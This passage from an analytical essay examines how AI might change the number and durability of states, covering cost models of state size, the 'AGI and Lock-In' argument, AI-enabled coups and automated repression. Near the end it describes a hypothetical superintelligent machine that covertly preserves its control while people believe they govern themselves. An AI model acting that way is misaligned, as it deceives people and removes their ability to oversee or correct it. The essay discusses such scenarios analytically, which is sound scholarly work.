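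AI could lower *a*. Good translation would let a court or a clinic serve anyone in their own language, and a single education ministry could run hundreds of different curricula. People would still disagree about some things, such as whether blasphemy should be a crime. AI could also lower *k*. A new state needs a tax office, a central bank and a foreign ministry, and software could do much of the work that now takes thousands of trained people.

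If today's 195 or so states were the optimal number, *a*/*k* would be 4 × 195², or about 152,000. The table shows how the number of states would change from that starting point.

| Effect of AI | Cheapest number of states |
|---|---|
| No effect | 195 |
| Differences cost people half as much (*a* halves) | 138 |
| A government costs half as much to run (*k* halves) | 276 |
| Both of these | 195 |
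| Each state must build its own advanced AI, and *k* quadruples | 98 |

The direction of the effect therefore depends on which cost falls faster. As the last row shows, AI could make governments more expensive as well as cheaper. A small state that can rent AI from abroad saves money, but one that can't trust foreign systems with its police and army would have to pay for its own.

None of these changes comes close to producing a world state. A single state minimizes total cost only if *a*/*k* is below 8. For the ratio to fall that far from 152,000, the cost of people's differences would have to fall about 19,000-fold, or 38,000-fold if running a government also became half as expensive. The starting point is debatable, since Alesina and Spolaore think the world usually has more countries than the number that minimizes total cost. If that number is 100 today, the cost of people's differences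 would still have to fall 5,000-fold.

AI translation could increase the number of states. If AI makes it easy to do business in any language, a small nation gives up less by leaving a large state. *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, by Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, argues that free trade also increases the number of states.

The greatest omission in the formula is force, including the threat from outside. *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* adds this threat to the model and suggests that small countries may have to pay more per head for defence. If AI makes attack easier, small states will want to merge or find protectors, but if it makes defence easier, they can stay small.

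The other part is force inside a state. The formula includes everyone's losses, even those of people in distant provinces, but a ruler who can coerce these people can ignore what they lose. Suppose a province yields 8 units a year in taxes and costs 10 to police. A purely self-interested ruler will let it go. If AI cuts the cost of policing to 5, he will keep it, even though the people there want independence as much as before. AI would then have produced a larger state without changing *a* or the ordinary cost of government. This seems a more plausible way for AI to reduce the number of states than making everyone content with the same laws.

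### Whether a government could last for millions of years

If large states still weakened for other reasons, cheaper policing would only slow their break-up. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that machines as capable as people could remove most of those reasons. Human institutions drift because their founders die, their successors want something else, and nobody can say what the founders would have decided. Error-correcting codes and spare copies can preserve digital records almost perfectly, so a government could store a complete AI system that understood the founders' aims and consult it thousands of years later about cases they never imagined. The government could also compare the AI systems in office with the stored original, and restore the original if they had begun to drift.

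AI of this kind could also do the work of police and armies, so the institution would not need the loyalty of later generations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it would be technically feasible for such an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. They leave open whether this will happen.

A state with an even chance of lasting 130 years, roughly the median Taagepera found for large states, has about a 0.5 per cent risk of collapse each year if the risk is constant. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about 7,700 times smaller. That would be an extraordinary improvement, but the record of human governments may be a poor guide, because the argument is that the usual causes of collapse would be gone.

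*Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a global tyranny with complete surveillance could probably withstand a popular revolution. But it suggests that dictatorships may not be attractors, because they have often changed from within, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin died and China did after Mao. Defenders of the lock-in argument can reply that both changes began with the death of a leader, and an AI system would not die. The argument is weaker for the first generation. The founders would have to agree on what to lock in, trust one another while they built it, and make an AI that truly shared their aims, which nobody yet knows how to verify.

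The argument also assumes much of what someone predicting a world government needs to prove. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create the institution and given it the means to defend itself. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a world government to form, though lock-in might explain why one would last.

### Help for rebels, and a division that never ends

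AI will serve activists as well as governments. The Human Rights Foundation is trying to give rights activists open-source AI that runs on their own computers, where the state can't see it, according to its *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12*. The newsletter also describes Indian activists contesting the police's use of facial recognition at recent youth protests, with cases now before the courts. Courts can protect people only where the government obeys them, which is one reason the same cameras can have very different effects in different countries.

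*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that powerful hacking tools will soon spread from the leading companies to their competitors and eventually to models anyone can download. A smaller group could then do serious damage to a state. The group's size matters because each extra conspirator makes discovery more likely. If a plot needs fifty people and each has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away, it stays secret about 36 per cent of the time. If surveillance raises each person's chance to 10 per cent, the plot almost never stays secret. But if AI also lets five people do the work of fifty, the plot stays secret 59 per cent of the time even under that surveillance, which is more often than the fifty-person plot did without it.

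Holding territory takes far more people than sabotaging a power grid, so AI is likely to help rebels disrupt large states more than it helps them found new ones. Existing small states are better placed than rebels because they already have territory, money and legal standing, and can use AI to make up for a shortage of soldiers and specialists.

AI would most weaken the case for an inevitable world state if it made every government more secure. Suppose the United States, China, Russia and a few others all learned to prevent coups, revolts and secession. They would not break up, but they would not collapse either, and collapse has been one of the main ways that states come to merge peacefully. East Germany joined West Germany within a year of its regime losing control, whereas North Korea's regime has kept control and Korea is still divided. If nuclear weapons also kept the great powers from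 conquering one another, the world could settle into a handful of permanent states, and this division would be an absorbing state just as a lasting singleton would be.

The outcome would depend on whether one power united the world before automated rule became reliable. If it did, the technology might make the union permanent. If several rival governments acquired the technology first, it would probably preserve them all.

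### Whether automated repression could outlast the desire for recognition

Wendt argues that a world government could not last if it refused its subjects equal recognition, because the subjects would keep resisting and the rulers would stay dissatisfied.

AI weakens the argument from resistance more than any earlier technology has. Resistance wears empires down because repression is expensive and because the soldiers enforcing it may come to sympathise with the rebels. If machines did the surveillance and fighting, repression would cost less and rulers would no longer need soldiers' loyalty. People might want recognition as strongly as ever but be unable to punish those who refuse it. Wendt admits that force can hold off demands for recognition for a time, and AI could make that time much longer.

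The rulers need not be dissatisfied either. The members of a small ruling class with automated servants could live as equals and ignore everyone else. A machine ruler might not want respect at all.

Some evidence supports Wendt. Compliance faded in Chen and Zhan's study, and Carrozza and colleagues think constant monitoring can destroy the public trust that even autocracies need. Grievances about land, wages and pollution persisted despite censorship. But this evidence concerns governments that still depend on people to do the monitoring and run the economy. It may not apply to a government that could do without its subjects' cooperation. No such government exists, so Wendt's claim has not yet been tested in the hardest case.

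A stable automated tyranny would refute Wendt's claim that a legitimate world state is inevitable, because it would be a lasting alternative without that legitimacy.

People might also come to accept such a government. Guo found that Chinese respondents became more willing to support surveillance after reading official messages that presented it as care, fairness or respect for authority. A message about looking after the elderly and children raised support by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. Her sample included few people from regions such as Xinjiang, where residents have much more to fear, so her findings apply mainly to people who don't expect to be targets.

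Bostrom imagines a more extreme case, in which a superintelligent machine enforces a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly notice it in their daily lives. They could hold elections, respect one another's rights and believe they governed themselves, while the machine prevented any decision that threatened its control. Wendt could object that they lacked real recognition, since their rights would depend on a machine that had no obligation to them. He has said that the need for recognition can exist even when nobody feels it. But people are unlikely to revolt against control they don't know about.
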